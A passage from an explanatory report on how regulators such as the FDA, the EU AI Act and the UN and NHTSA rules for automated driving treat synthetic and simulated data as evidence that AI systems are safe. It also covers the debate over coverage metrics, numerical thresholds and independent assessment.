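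The FDA's glossary defines synthetic data as artificially created data, generally meant to reproduce the structure of patient data without containing information about real individuals. The definition does not establish how much weight such data carry in an application. Separate FDA guidance on the credibility of computer models, finalised in 2023, ties the evidence a company needs to the consequences of a wrong decision based on the model. It covers models built on physical or biological principles and excludes machine learning. A company that adds tumours to scans with a physical model of the scanner can therefore use the guidance, but it does not directly cover scans generated by a diffusion model.

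FDA researchers have shown that physical simulation can answer some regulatory questions. In a 2018 study called VICTRE, they simulated 2,986 patients to compare two methods of breast imaging. The newer method revealed lesions better, as it had in a trial with real patients. That supports using simulation to compare imaging machines, but such a study does not measure how often a particular network would miss cancer in real patients.

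### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets general legal duties for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Providers must document where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled them, and what they assumed the data represent. They must also look for harmful biases and for gaps that could prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the purpose requires.

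The text adopted in 2024 mentions synthetic data mainly as a way to protect privacy. Providers may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Article 10 does not settle whether a synthetic test set can show that a system is accurate.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

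Hawkins's use of German signs for a British car looks like the kind of mismatch Article 10 addresses, but the article would not apply directly even if the car were sold in the EU. The Act exempts vehicles and aircraft from most of its provisions because they have their own approval laws. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 10 may therefore affect cars and aircraft indirectly, and EASA drafted its 2025 proposal partly to reflect those requirements in aviation rules.

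Under the 2024 text, Article 10 applies directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to the same group as vehicles and aircraft, so device makers cannot assume that Article 10 will continue to apply to them directly.

### Who decides how much is enough?

These texts use words such as "sufficient", "necessary" and "reasonable" without setting general numerical limits for them. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves each project to set its own limits. Stefani and colleagues proposed limits for representativeness, but these have no regulatory force.

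There are good technical reasons not to set one numerical threshold for every system. A simulator whose results differ from reality in 0.2% of matched tests is valuable for a detector that fails 10% of the time, but may be useless for one that fails 0.1% of the time. A fixed coverage score would also mean different things for a shuttle on one route and a car that drives across a continent.

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, welcomes the UN rules as technology-neutral. Under draft guidance for the regulation, manufacturers explain how they apply the human-driver standard, and similarly no single method is presumed better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Officials were still discussing a revised version in September 2026.

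But letting developers choose the coverage measure can also hide a weak dataset. In the stop-sign example, 20 well-chosen conditions can cover every pair of values but only about 1% of the 1,728 full combinations, so a developer could truthfully report the coverage of the same data as 100% or about 1%.

Consumer and industry groups both object to the lack of a measurable standard. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, said that nobody has defined the baseline or how to demonstrate equivalence. It also said that the simulation rules are too prescriptive, even covering the qualifications of individual staff, but lack a clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. These complaints are compatible, since a company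 may want a clear target and freedom in how to reach it.

The two groups disagree about who should judge the evidence. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance replies that outside reviewers also rely on subjective judgement and may lack the technical capacity to assess a system across the full range of real situations. This is a fair warning, but it also applies to the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in the answer.

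Regulators could reduce the problem without setting one number for every system. They could require developers to commit to their measures and limits before seeing the results, and have an independent assessor check whether those limits support the claimed failure rate. For perception, they could also set a test with images that the developers have never seen. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 79% at least somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles. Such a test would not be easy to design, and a regulator would have to choose the images and the pass mark for each operating domain.
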